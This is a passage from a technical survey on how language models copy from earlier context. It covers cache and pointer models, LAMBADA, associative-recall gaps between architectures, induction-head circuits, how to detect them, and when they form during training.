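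The cache improved predictions by 0.17 nats for a network that already used some of its context but used the distant part badly, so this figure isn't the value of repetition in Wikipedia on its own. On the same test articles, the full cache gave a gain of 0.37 nats for an LSTM trained on a fiftieth as much text, so the gain depends heavily on the model.

The weight $\lambda$ in these caches is fixed, although copying helps at some words and hurts at others. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, trained a network to set the weight separately for each word. The network divides its probability between the ordinary vocabulary and a pointer, which selects among the last 100 words. This lowered perplexity on WikiText-2, a smaller Wikipedia collection, from 100.9 to 80.8.

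In tests on Wall Street Journal text, the gains were largest for rare words. The surname "Rosenthal" had occurred three times in training, and the network predicted it after "Mr." almost entirely by pointing 65 words back. The network also pointed to wrong words with high confidence. For example, where the text read "Gen. Noriega", it pointed 97 words back to a General Douglas. Recent transformers with a built-in copy head, such as those in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), use this design again.

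### LAMBADA as a copying task

In *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017) noticed that the missing word appears earlier in 83% of the passages in LAMBADA, the last-word guessing test that had seemed to require a broad understanding of the story. They turned the task into choosing one of the words already in the passage and reached 49.0% accuracy. The previous best was 7.3%, which Paperno and colleagues had obtained by picking a capitalised word from the passage at random.

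They used neural readers, networks built to answer questions about a text, and trained them on 1.6 million passages from novels, each chosen because its last word also appeared earlier in the passage. Restricting the answer to words in the passage accounts for only a little of the improvement, and the rest came from choosing the right word among them. An LSTM language model with the same restriction scored 9.2%, and always choosing the passage's most frequent word, excluding words like "the", scored 11.7%. When only one name in the passage could fit, the best neural reader was right in eight cases out of nine.

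The 83% is therefore a loose upper limit on what copying could achieve on this test, and a crude copying rule gets nowhere near it. LAMBADA is also a very unusual sample of text, as a comparison with unfiltered passages from the same kind of novel shows:

| | LAMBADA | Unfiltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Last word appears earlier in the passage | 83% | 14% |
| Perplexity of an LSTM | 4,088 | 94 |
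| Perplexity with a neural cache added | 138 | 129 |
| Accuracy of an ordinary LSTM | 0% | 21.9% |
| Accuracy of the best reader restricted to the passage | 49.0% | 9.3% |

The perplexities come from Grave and colleagues and the accuracies from Chu and colleagues. The same cache lowered loss by 3.4 nats per word on LAMBADA but raised it by 0.3 nats on ordinary passages, where it often gave extra probability to words that were not about to recur. The strict selection of passages for LAMBADA had made copyable answers about six times as common.

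### Repeated pairs and the gap between architectures

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) later looked for copyable tokens in ordinary training text. Their paper, *Zoology*, investigated why gated convolution models, which use less compute than attention, had a higher loss. A convolution combines information from earlier positions using fixed weights that depend on how far away each position is, while attention uses weights that depend on the content at those positions.

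They trained both kinds with 70 to 360 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They then marked every token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens seen earlier in the same context, excluding pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in training, such as "of the", because a model can memorise them. They called the marked tokens AR hits, for associative recall. If a passage mentions Tim Rice twice, the second "Rice" is an AR hit.

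Associative recall (AR) hits made up 6.4% of the tokens but accounted for an average of 82% of the difference in quality between gated convolutions and attention. The difference was largest for the token pairs that were rarest in training. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted AR hits better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

Recall of repeated pairs accounts for 82% of the difference between two kinds of model that both read the context, not 82% of the total benefit of context. If both kinds use the topic equally well, the topic adds nothing to that difference, however much it lowers each model's loss. To find recall's share of the total benefit, a researcher would have to compare one model's losses with and without the distant text, then measure how much of the reduction occurs on tokens that a copying rule could have predicted.

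The 82% has also not held up as a general figure for differences between architectures. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) applied nearly the same test to four newer designs that compress everything read so far into a fixed-size memory. The models had about 340 million parameters and were trained on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. AR hits made up only 1.7% of tokens.

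The newer designs did worse than ordinary attention on AR hits, by 0.12 to 0.22 nats per hit. But AR hits are only 2% of tokens, so by the paper's losses and token counts, they account for only about 7% of the total deficit for one design and 15–20% for two others. These shares are rough because the paper rounds losses to a hundredth of a nat. The fourth design had a lower overall loss than attention.

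The discrepancy comes partly from differences in the text. With the same tokenizer, 40.8% of tokens in a subset of the Pile completed a pair seen earlier in the context, compared with 22.7% in FineWeb-Edu. The definition of a repeat matters at least as much, because the great majority of those repeated pairs are common ones that the AR-hit test excludes. Şahin and colleagues used another rule and masked 31.7% of training tokens as copyable.

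Lindqvist and Orvieto also separated two things that a cache blends together, the return of a word and the return of the words before it. The attention model's loss on rare tokens was 5.8 nats at their first mention in a context. At the second mention, it was about 4.0 nats if the preceding token was different and about 1.8 if it was the same. The comparison is loose because the two groups contain different tokens, but a matching preceding token seems to lower the loss at least as much as the earlier mention itself. The preceding token was different in 56% of second mentions, and a rule that matches on it would have missed all of these.

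### Estimates of the copyable share

Fathi (2026), in *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, directly measured how much of the benefit of distant context comes from repetition, though in music rather than text. Fathi trained small transformers on folk melodies, with a separate model for each context length from 6 to 336 tokens. The longest context cut the loss by 71% (0.68 nats per token) compared with the shortest, and a simple copying rule recovered 94% of that reduction. The gain disappeared when Fathi overwrote the earlier occurrence of a passage, while equally large damage elsewhere in the context did little harm.

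Folk tunes are an extreme case because their scores contain repeat signs, and the software that prepared the data wrote out every repeated section note for note. In classical scores and piano performances, where exact repeats are much rarer, the longest context cut the loss by only 18% and 9%. The same experimental design could be used on prose, but the 94% figure for folk tunes can't be applied there.

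*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) offers indirect evidence about prose. Oskin recorded where all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B, an open model, attended in passages from four novels, and turned these patterns into simple rules for guessing the next word. Looking more than 64 tokens back improved the guesses only by copying what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. This copying rule applied at between a tenth and a fifth of positions. Rules that chose the earlier occurrence from the text alone gave a little over half of the improvement that the heads gave.

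So a fairly simple rule can do much of the copying that a trained model does. This does not yet show that copying accounts for most of the benefit of distant text. Oskin scored the rules by how often they matched the model's top prediction, rather than by a fall in loss. Every rule also guessed a word taken directly from the position a head attended to, so a head that gave the model better information about the subject or the speaker would have scored nothing.

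### What repetition leaves out

A text's topic makes some words more likely even before they first appear. Church tested this by using the first half of each news story as a search query and collecting the words of the most similar stories. In stories from 1991, "peace" had a 50% chance of appearing in the second half if it was in the first. If it was missing from the first half, the chance was 6.2% when it was common to similar stories and 0.9% when it was not. "Laid-off" was much more likely in a story that had already mentioned "layoffs" and "cuts", although a rule that only copies earlier words could not have produced it.

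Some models seem to store a text's topic separately from its exact words. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes tests on models that combine attention with a fixed-size running memory. The researchers showed the models a list containing "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep" was in it. The models correctly answered no when they had access only to the attention part's record of the list, but often answered yes when they had access only to the running memory.

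The running memory may matter more for ordinary prediction. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that disabling the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5, which maintain such a memory, raised the loss on books more than disabling attention did. Disabling attention did more damage when the task was to look up answers in a document. But recurrent layers also process nearby text, so this doesn't isolate how much a distant topic helps.

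Topic and repetition are hard to separate in practice, since a story about hostages repeats "hostages" because of what it is about. A cache's success at predicting the word therefore reflects both. Replacing the earlier occurrences with "captives" would help to distinguish them, because it would remove the repetition while keeping the topic.

Texts also refer back to people and things without reusing the words. A novel may call Ottoline Varga "she", "the keeper" or "the old woman at Skerrow". Chu and colleagues sorted 100 LAMBADA passages by what is needed to answer them. On those that required working out what such an expression referred to, their best model was right 38% of the time and a human 90%. Current models also do poorly at this over long distances. In Oskin's tests, models could find a passage from a description of its contents 95% of the time when it was fairly close. At 32,000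 tokens and beyond, the rate fell to 0–16%, even for a model with 70 billion parameters.

Plot and argument are even harder to reduce to copying. By the last page of a detective novel, the murderer's name has appeared hundreds of times, but so have the names of the other suspects. A copying rule can supply the candidates, but the reader needs clues such as alibis or a lie in an earlier chapter to choose among them.

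## How induction heads copy from earlier text

Cache and pointer models copy by design, but an ordinary transformer has to learn to copy, which it usually does early in training. The learned mechanism requires an induction head and, in an earlier layer, a previous-token head. The previous-token head records at each position which token came just before, and the induction head searches these records.

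### The circuit on five tokens

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trace this circuit on the sequence "a b c a b" in *What Survives the Reset*. After the second "b", the model should predict "c", because "c" followed the first "b".

The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes the token it finds there into the residual stream:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
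|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Record the head writes | none | "preceded by a" | "preceded by b" | "preceded by c" | "preceded by a" |

Position 3 now holds both its own token, "c", and the record "preceded by b". At position 5, the induction head attends to position 3 because that record matches the current token, "b". It then copies the "c", which raises the score of "c" as the next token. One step earlier, at the second "a", the same two heads would have predicted "b", because position 2 holds the record "preceded by a".

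This copying works regardless of what the tokens mean, but it requires a previous-token head. When Fittschen and colleagues disabled both previous-token heads in a model with 127 million parameters, one induction head's average attention to the correct position fell from 0.70 to 0.01.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, scaled by the vectors' length $d$. The head then turns the scores into its attention weights:

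$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{i,j'}}}.$$

In the example, the query at position 5 represents "b" and the key at position 3 represents "preceded by b", so their dot product is large. If that score is 6 and the other four are 0, position 3 gets an attention weight of $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or about 0.99.

The weights that produce queries and keys form the head's query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends. The weights that produce the value and the head's final output form its output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what it writes. At position 3, the QK circuit reads the record of "b", while the OV circuit reads "c" from a different part of the same stream. Because the QK circuit needs no information about "c", the head can copy pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training.

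Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a different arrangement in GPT-2, which adds explicit position information to the stream. At the second "b", the earlier head attends to the first "b" and copies that token's position, 2. The induction head then adds one to this number and attends to position 3. This version also takes two heads in sequence.

### Why the circuit needs two layers

In a one-layer model, the key at position 3 can reflect only "c" and its position, because no earlier head has written anything to the stream. The query at the second "b" therefore can't match on the fact that "c" came after the first "b". One-layer models do copy, but crudely, by attending to any earlier token that would generally be a plausible continuation. After "Ottoline", such a head might raise the score of every surname in the story, not just hers. Olsson and colleagues found that these simpler heads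 don't give one-layer models the large fall in loss over the context that two-layer models have.

A one-layer model could make up for the missing layer by being very wide. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved roughly how wide. Suppose the model has $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision per number. To copy correctly on every sequence of length $n$, it needs

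$$h \cdot m \cdot p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c$. A two-layer model can do the same with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

The proof uses a sequence of $k$ pairs followed by a question mark. Each pair is a marker followed by a bit, 0 or 1. One marker is also a question mark and the rest are 0, so the correct prediction at the end is the bit after the earlier question mark. At the last position, each head adds up what it has extracted from the earlier positions. With only one layer, what it extracts from a bit can't depend on the marker beside it, so the bits' combined contribution is the same wherever the earlier question mark is. Any of the $k$ bits could be the answer, so this contribution has to preserve all of them, but it can hold only about $h \cdot m \cdot p$ bits.

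*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of explicit constructions, states the same limit for single-layer models. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers are enough, with one head each and no MLPs.

The theorem doesn't fully explain why real one-layer models lack induction heads, since many of them are wide enough that it doesn't rule induction heads out. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, a residual stream of 768 numbers and a window of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the product of heads, width and precision, $h \cdot m \cdot p$, is about 147,000, far more than the window's length. One-layer models of this size may instead have trouble learning the task. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and others, who found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers.

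A small change to attention can also take the place of the first layer. Olsson and colleagues trained models in which each key is a blend of a position's own key and the key before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. The key at "c" then includes information about "b" from the start, so a single layer can make the match.

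### Finding induction heads in a trained model

A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so researchers use an automatic test to find the induction heads. They give the model a sequence of $L$ random tokens and then the same sequence again. Ordinary word statistics are no help here, and the model can predict the second half only by copying. At position $i$ in the second half, the current token last occurred at $i-L$, so the token to copy is at $i-L+1$. The prefix-matching score is the head's average attention to that position:

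$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\;i-L+1}.$$

Fittschen and colleagues average this over 16 sequences with $L = 128$ and call a head an induction head if it scores above 0.3. In an untrained model the score is about 0.006.

The score measures only where a head attends, which is the work of the QK circuit. Logit attribution measures the OV circuit. A logit is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Since a head adds its output to the stream from which the model computes logits, a researcher can calculate the head's direct effect on the logit of any token $w$:

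$$\text{direct effect on } w = u_w^\top W_O\, r_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the weighted sum that the head has collected, $W_O$ is its output weights, and $u_w$ is the vector that the model's last step uses to score $w$. If a head consistently raises the logit of the token it attends to, it is copying. Olsson and colleagues condense this into a copying score between −1 and 1, and they require an induction head to show both prefix matching and copying. They give scores for three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters:

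| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps to translate | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to almost exactly the right places but has little direct effect on the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output before it affects the prediction. Logit attribution skips those layers, so it can underestimate the effect of a head that contributes through them.

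Prefix matching has different limitations. A head can attend strongly to a position but copy almost no information from it if the value vector there is small. The test also uses random tokens, which don't form words, so it can miss heads that copy units larger than a single token.

Neither score measures how much of a head's usefulness on ordinary text comes from exact copying. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a more direct test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood researchers replaced the attention weights of individual heads in two-layer models with idealised ones, then compared the resulting loss with the loss from disabling the head. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the benefit of the previous-token head. Attending only to exact matches preserved about 65% of the benefit of the induction head,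 and adding matches on the last two tokens preserved another 10%. Even in these small models, about a quarter of the induction head's benefit came from something looser than exact matching.

### When a token has had several continuations

The rule is ambiguous if the current token has already had more than one successor. In the sequence "a b c d b e a b", an induction head that matches on a single token would divide its attention between "c" and "e". The second-last token could resolve the ambiguity, because the last "b" and the "b" before "c" both follow "a".

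In principle, a more elaborate circuit can match on more tokens without needing many more layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match on any fixed number of preceding tokens. Earlier constructions with one head per layer used three layers.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested whether trained models do this. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each arrangement eight times, with the repetitions shuffled. Each token could therefore be followed by several others, and the correct one depended on the current arrangement. In a harder version, the arrangements formed larger repeating blocks.

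Three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Some induction heads in later layers, which the researchers call adaptive, gradually came to attend to the successor from the right arrangement. Heads in earlier layers mostly stayed static and spread their attention over all the successors. When the researchers disabled all the induction heads, the two smaller models performed at chance and the largest did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

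Adaptive heads need information about more than one earlier token. Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of each head to detect whether the current arrangement was the same as the one before it. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate for some heads, which the researchers call context-matching heads. One of these, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, always attended to the immediately preceding token, like an ordinary previous-token head. When the researchers disabled it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token but nearly lost the ability to choose the right one.

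That result is surprising if the disabled head only recorded the preceding token, because the induction head should then have stopped finding successors at all. Other heads presumably supplied that record. Saanum and colleagues suggest that several heads in successive layers, each attending one token back, can together pass information forward, so that the record at a position describes several earlier tokens.

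They also tried ordinary sentences. One mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends with how much the writer liked "San" after seeing the Alamo. An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio", while a static one attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco". The pattern held over 32 such prompts. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with random tokens, because the researchers only measured attention and did not disable any heads. Some of the sentences also require outside knowledge that other parts of the model must supply, such as which of Stephen King and Stephen Hawking writes fiction.

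### Copying whole words and meanings

A mechanism that copies one token at a time has to locate its position in the earlier text again for each token of a multi-token word, and it can't translate a word into one with a different number of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified heads that copy a word as a unit.

The researchers' test uses words such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The first prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens and a final "w", after which the model should predict "ax". The second prompt replaces everything in the first half with other tokens, which leaves nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second. The next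 token at that point is "w", so if the inserted output raises the probability of "ax" one step later, at the final "w", the head has probably carried information about the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues scored every head in four models of about seven to eight billion parameters by its effect on the second token of a word. The highest-scoring heads, which they call concept induction heads, were largely different from the ones that copied single random tokens. When they replaced the words with random tokens, the largest effects on the second token were at least three times smaller. Concept induction heads therefore seem to carry meaningful units rather than arbitrary strings.

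Token and concept induction heads also attend to different places. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token induction head attends to "window", the piece it is about to copy. A concept induction head tends to attend to "ane", where the model has already combined the pieces. The usual prefix-matching score measures only attention to the next token, so it can miss concept induction heads. Feucht and colleagues also measured attention to the last token of the word, and weighted all attention by the size of the value vector to discount positions that contribute almost nothing.

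The researchers tested the two routes by disabling each group of heads. They gave the models a list of ten words and asked for a copy, a translation, or a list of synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the token induction heads ruined the copying of nonsense strings but left translation intact. Disabling the concept induction heads ruined translation but left the copying of nonsense strings intact. The model could still copy English words when either group was disabled, presumably because the other group was enough. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia were less clear when the researchers disabled its token heads. In Llama-2-7B, the division between the two groups was weaker for single-token words.

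With 32 token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat, changing the word order and dropping phrases. Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as more compact code that does the same thing. Suppressing only verbatim copying may therefore leave the copying of meaning in place. Both kinds of copying carry over content from the context, whereas function-vector heads represent the task that a few-shot prompt demonstrates.

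Some heads combine literal and looser copying. Olsson and colleagues wrote lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird", each with a number labelling its pattern (a month and an animal, a colour and an animal, and so on). The pattern-matching head in the table above attended from a new line to earlier lines with the same pattern about 65% of the time. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different pattern. The same head scored 0.94 on repeated random tokens. These examples make it plausible that one mechanism can do both kinds of copying, matching on whatever features the earlier layers provide. But Olsson and colleagues chose the examples by hand and could not trace the mechanism in a model of that size.

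### Copying over longer distances

The copying rule has no built-in limit on distance. In the construction from *How Transformers Get Rich*, the second layer compares tokens by content alone, so the match between "b" and "preceded by b" is as good after ten thousand tokens as after two.

Trained heads don't have this property, and one possible reason is the attention formula. Suppose again that the correct position has a score of 6 and every other position has a score of 0. The correct position gets 76% of the attention when there are 127 others, but only 16% when there are 2,047, because the many small weights add up. To keep the same share, its score has to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions.

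Position encoding may be another reason. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, with each pair rotating at its own speed. Fittschen and colleagues found that the previous-token heads they studied used the fast pairs to find the previous position. In the induction heads, the 12 slowest of the 32 pairs held 84–88% of the strength of the queries and keys. These slow pairs hardly rotate over short distances, so they allow the heads to match tokens by content.

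In the model Fittschen and colleagues used, the fastest of those 12 slow pairs turns about 0.003 radians per token, according to the model's formula. Over the 128-token gap in their test, it turns 23 degrees, which barely affects the match. Over 1,000 tokens, it makes half a turn and counts against the match it supported at short range, while the slowest pair turns only about 8 degrees. A head that relied on all 12 pairs would match less well at 1,000 tokens than at 128. This is a calculation for one small model, which they didn't test at longer gaps, and other models may use different speeds.

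*Copy-Paste Language Models* measured the decline directly in models with 1.7 billion parameters, using the usual test of a run of random tokens followed by its repeat, at various lengths. Ordinary models predicted the repeat less well as it got longer. With a run of 1,024 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the repeat, although its training window was twice as long as the whole sequence. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would have had a loss of 10.8 nats, so the model typically gave the right token only about a twentieth of the probability that a uniform guess would.

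The same paper adds a dedicated copy head at the end of the model, beside the output layer that scores the vocabulary. It works much like the pointer of Merity and colleagues, but it can select from the whole context rather than the last 100 words. With a copy head, a model with full attention and a model that alternates full attention with a 256-token sliding window both predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested.

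These models also had fewer induction heads in their ordinary layers. In the paper's test on a sequence of 128 tokens including the repeat, they had 4 heads with scores above 0.3, compared with 13–15 in the ordinary models. The copy head can take over the induction head's role, but the layers below it still have to record what came before each token. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies, at least when comparing different architectures.

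The paper attributes much of the ordinary models' difficulty to the output layer. During training, the error signal has to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the model, and more than 99% of its strength is lost on the way. The copy head provides a second path. Three experiments support this account:

- When the researchers blocked the signal from the copy head to the layers below, most of the benefit disappeared.
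- On sequences that repeat a single symbol, an ordinary model with 135 million parameters reached only 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of 512,000 tokens. Models with a copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size.
- The copy head gave no improvement in models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is too small to create the bottleneck.

This explains why ordinary models learn to copy poorly, but not why their copying gets worse with distance, since the vocabulary is the same size at every length. The copy head also differs in that it compares its queries and keys without rotating them by position, which could matter here.

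A second test in the paper went far beyond the training window of 4,096 tokens. The researchers hid a seven-digit number in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and checked whether the models could retrieve it. The figures are average scores over all lengths and positions:

| Attention in the ordinary layers | Without copy head | With copy head |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 49.7 | 54.8 |
| Full and sliding window mixed | 58.2 | 83.6 |
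| Sliding window of 256 tokens | 14.3 | 99.4 |

The copy head helped least in the model with full attention, even though every layer of that model could attend directly to the number. This is probably because the model's ordinary layers had to attend over distances that did not occur in training, which could distort the vectors that the copy head compares. In the sliding-window model, each ordinary layer attends over at most 256 tokens regardless of text length, so only the copy head has to work at distances that did not occur in training.

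## When induction heads form in training and what they are worth

Induction heads usually appear suddenly, early in training. Olsson and colleagues documented this in 34 transformers, and they based their claim that induction heads drive in-context learning largely on other changes that happened at the same time. Later researchers have explained much of why the heads appear so suddenly, and Fittschen and colleagues have measured how useful the circuit is by moving it from one model to another.

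### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured each model at a series of checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Their small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some with attention only. They saved 200 checkpoints of each small model. Their larger models had up to 13 billion parameters but only 14 or 15 checkpoints each.

Measured at each checkpoint and averaged over many texts, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th until a model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. The gap reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. This means that the probability a model gave the correct token (as a geometric average) was at most 1.16 times as high at position 500 as at position 50 before the change, and about 1.5 times as high after it. The loss also kept falling past the 50th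 token of a text after the change, where previously it had largely levelled off.

Induction heads formed in the same window, as measured by prefix-matching scores. One-layer models showed neither change. The change also shows up in the training loss, which normally falls more and more slowly but here briefly falls faster, making a visible bump in the curve. Because the training loss averages over all kinds of tokens, the effect of most new skills, such as arithmetic, would be far too small to see.

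The opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book illustrates what the models had learned. After the change, they were much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", which recurs in the passage. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so a model that had just learned to copy would predict "Dursley" again.

After the change, the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in every model with at least two layers, up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so it cancels when one later loss is subtracted from another. The difference is therefore a poor measure of how good a model is overall. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) tested a model that runs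 some of its layers twice. It had a larger token-loss difference than an ordinary model, but its loss was higher even at the end of the text.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest an alternative, that models might learn at this point to combine the work of different layers in general. That would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that also use distant text. They offer six lines of evidence and rate how well each supports the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

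| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
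| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help with later tokens | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Small and large models behave alike on every measure | – | – | Analogy |

The architectural test used the blended keys described earlier, which let a single layer form an induction head. If induction heads cause the sudden improvement, one-layer models with this modification should show it too, and deeper models might show it sooner. The modified one-layer model did show the sudden improvement, which one-layer models had not shown before, and the modified two-layer model showed it earlier than usual.

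Barez and colleagues explain that ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that point in training, but not that the ability developed because the head formed. Changing when the head can form tests the second claim directly. The test isn't perfectly specific, because the modified keys give every head information about the preceding token, which could also help mechanisms other than induction heads.

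The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference, while removing most other heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues explain that many tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or by copying, so copying helps more when that general knowledge is damaged.

In models with MLPs, the same ablations are harder to interpret because some in-context learning could come from interactions between attention and MLPs. The researchers did no ablations on the large models, where testing every head at every checkpoint would have taken a great deal of compute. For those models, the evidence for the claim is the coincidence in time, a few hand-picked examples and the resemblance to small models. The coincidence in time is also weaker evidence there because the large models have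 so few checkpoints.

### Timing in other models

Induction heads form early in more recent models too. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined three open models that use about a billion parameters per token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the token to be copied was at least 50 times its average attention to other tokens. All three models had at least three such heads within roughly the first 2% of training.

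The number of tokens read by that point varies enormously between studies, but the number of training steps (updates to the weights) varies much less. In the table, the ranges for Pythia and OLMo are the gaps between consecutive checkpoints, and the steps for the 127-million-parameter model follow from its batch size:

| Model | Tokens read when induction heads form | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
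| Small models of Olsson and colleagues | 2.5–5 billion | 2,500–5,000 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters (Xu) | 1.1–6.3 billion | 512–3,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters (Xu) | 10–23 billion | 5,000–11,000 |
| 127-million-parameter model of Fittschen and colleagues | 21–42 million | 1,300–2,600 |

The last model formed induction heads after training on about a hundredth as many tokens as the models of Olsson and colleagues, but it also trained on far fewer tokens per step. Aoyama and colleagues later fitted a formula that predicts the timing from batch size and context size.

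*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found that these samples were spread evenly over training. Influential samples from much earlier or later worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the window where the heads emerge. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the samples in that window. These results suggest that the change is not sudden because the model happens to meet unusually useful text at that moment.

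### Why the change is abrupt

A copying circuit is useless until all its parts work, so at first the model gains very little by improving any one of them. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model in which three quantities have to multiply to the right value. Shrunk to three single numbers with a target of 1, its loss is

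$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc).$$

The speed at which $a$ improves is proportional to $bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, $bc$ is only 0.01, so progress is very slow at first. The numbers take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, when their product is only 0.125. They then take just 1.4 more units to reach 0.9, when their product is 0.73. As a result, the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops.

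If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, $a$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units. It rises fastest at the very start, so there is no plateau. If a researcher supplies some parts of a circuit ready-made and the plateau disappears, then the plateau came from the interaction between those parts and the rest.

Singh and colleagues applied this test to real transformers using a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced the output of chosen parts of the model with what those parts would produce if they already worked. Earlier studies had mostly intervened on finished models or saved checkpoints, which can't show how one part's development affects another's.

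The models had two attention layers and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the two characters. The model had to give that character's label. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so memorising them didn't help. An ordinary model first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which made it right half the time. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

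Clamping only the attention pattern of a previous-token head, so that it attended perfectly from the start, hardly changed the shape of the loss curve. Clamping everything the first layer contributes shortened the sudden drop from 200,000 training steps to about 75,000 but did not remove it. With the whole matching process clamped, the model only had to learn to copy the label it found, and the loss fell smoothly from the beginning.

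From these and similar runs, they identified three parts that have to develop together: the first layer's record of the previous token, the induction head's matching, and its copying.

The copying step can delay the others, although researchers had often treated it as easy. Matching took longer to learn when the task used more kinds of character, and copying took much longer when it used more labels, but neither change slowed the other step. Each change delayed the drop in loss in the full model. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

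Their experiments also show how ablations can mislead. Several induction heads formed in the second layer, although one was enough. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point because the others compensated. When the strongest was the only second-layer head kept, the model was still about 98% accurate. A researcher who removed heads one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much. The extra heads did speed up learning, since models with only one second-layer head from the start took longer to solve the task.

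### Longer contexts and slower learning

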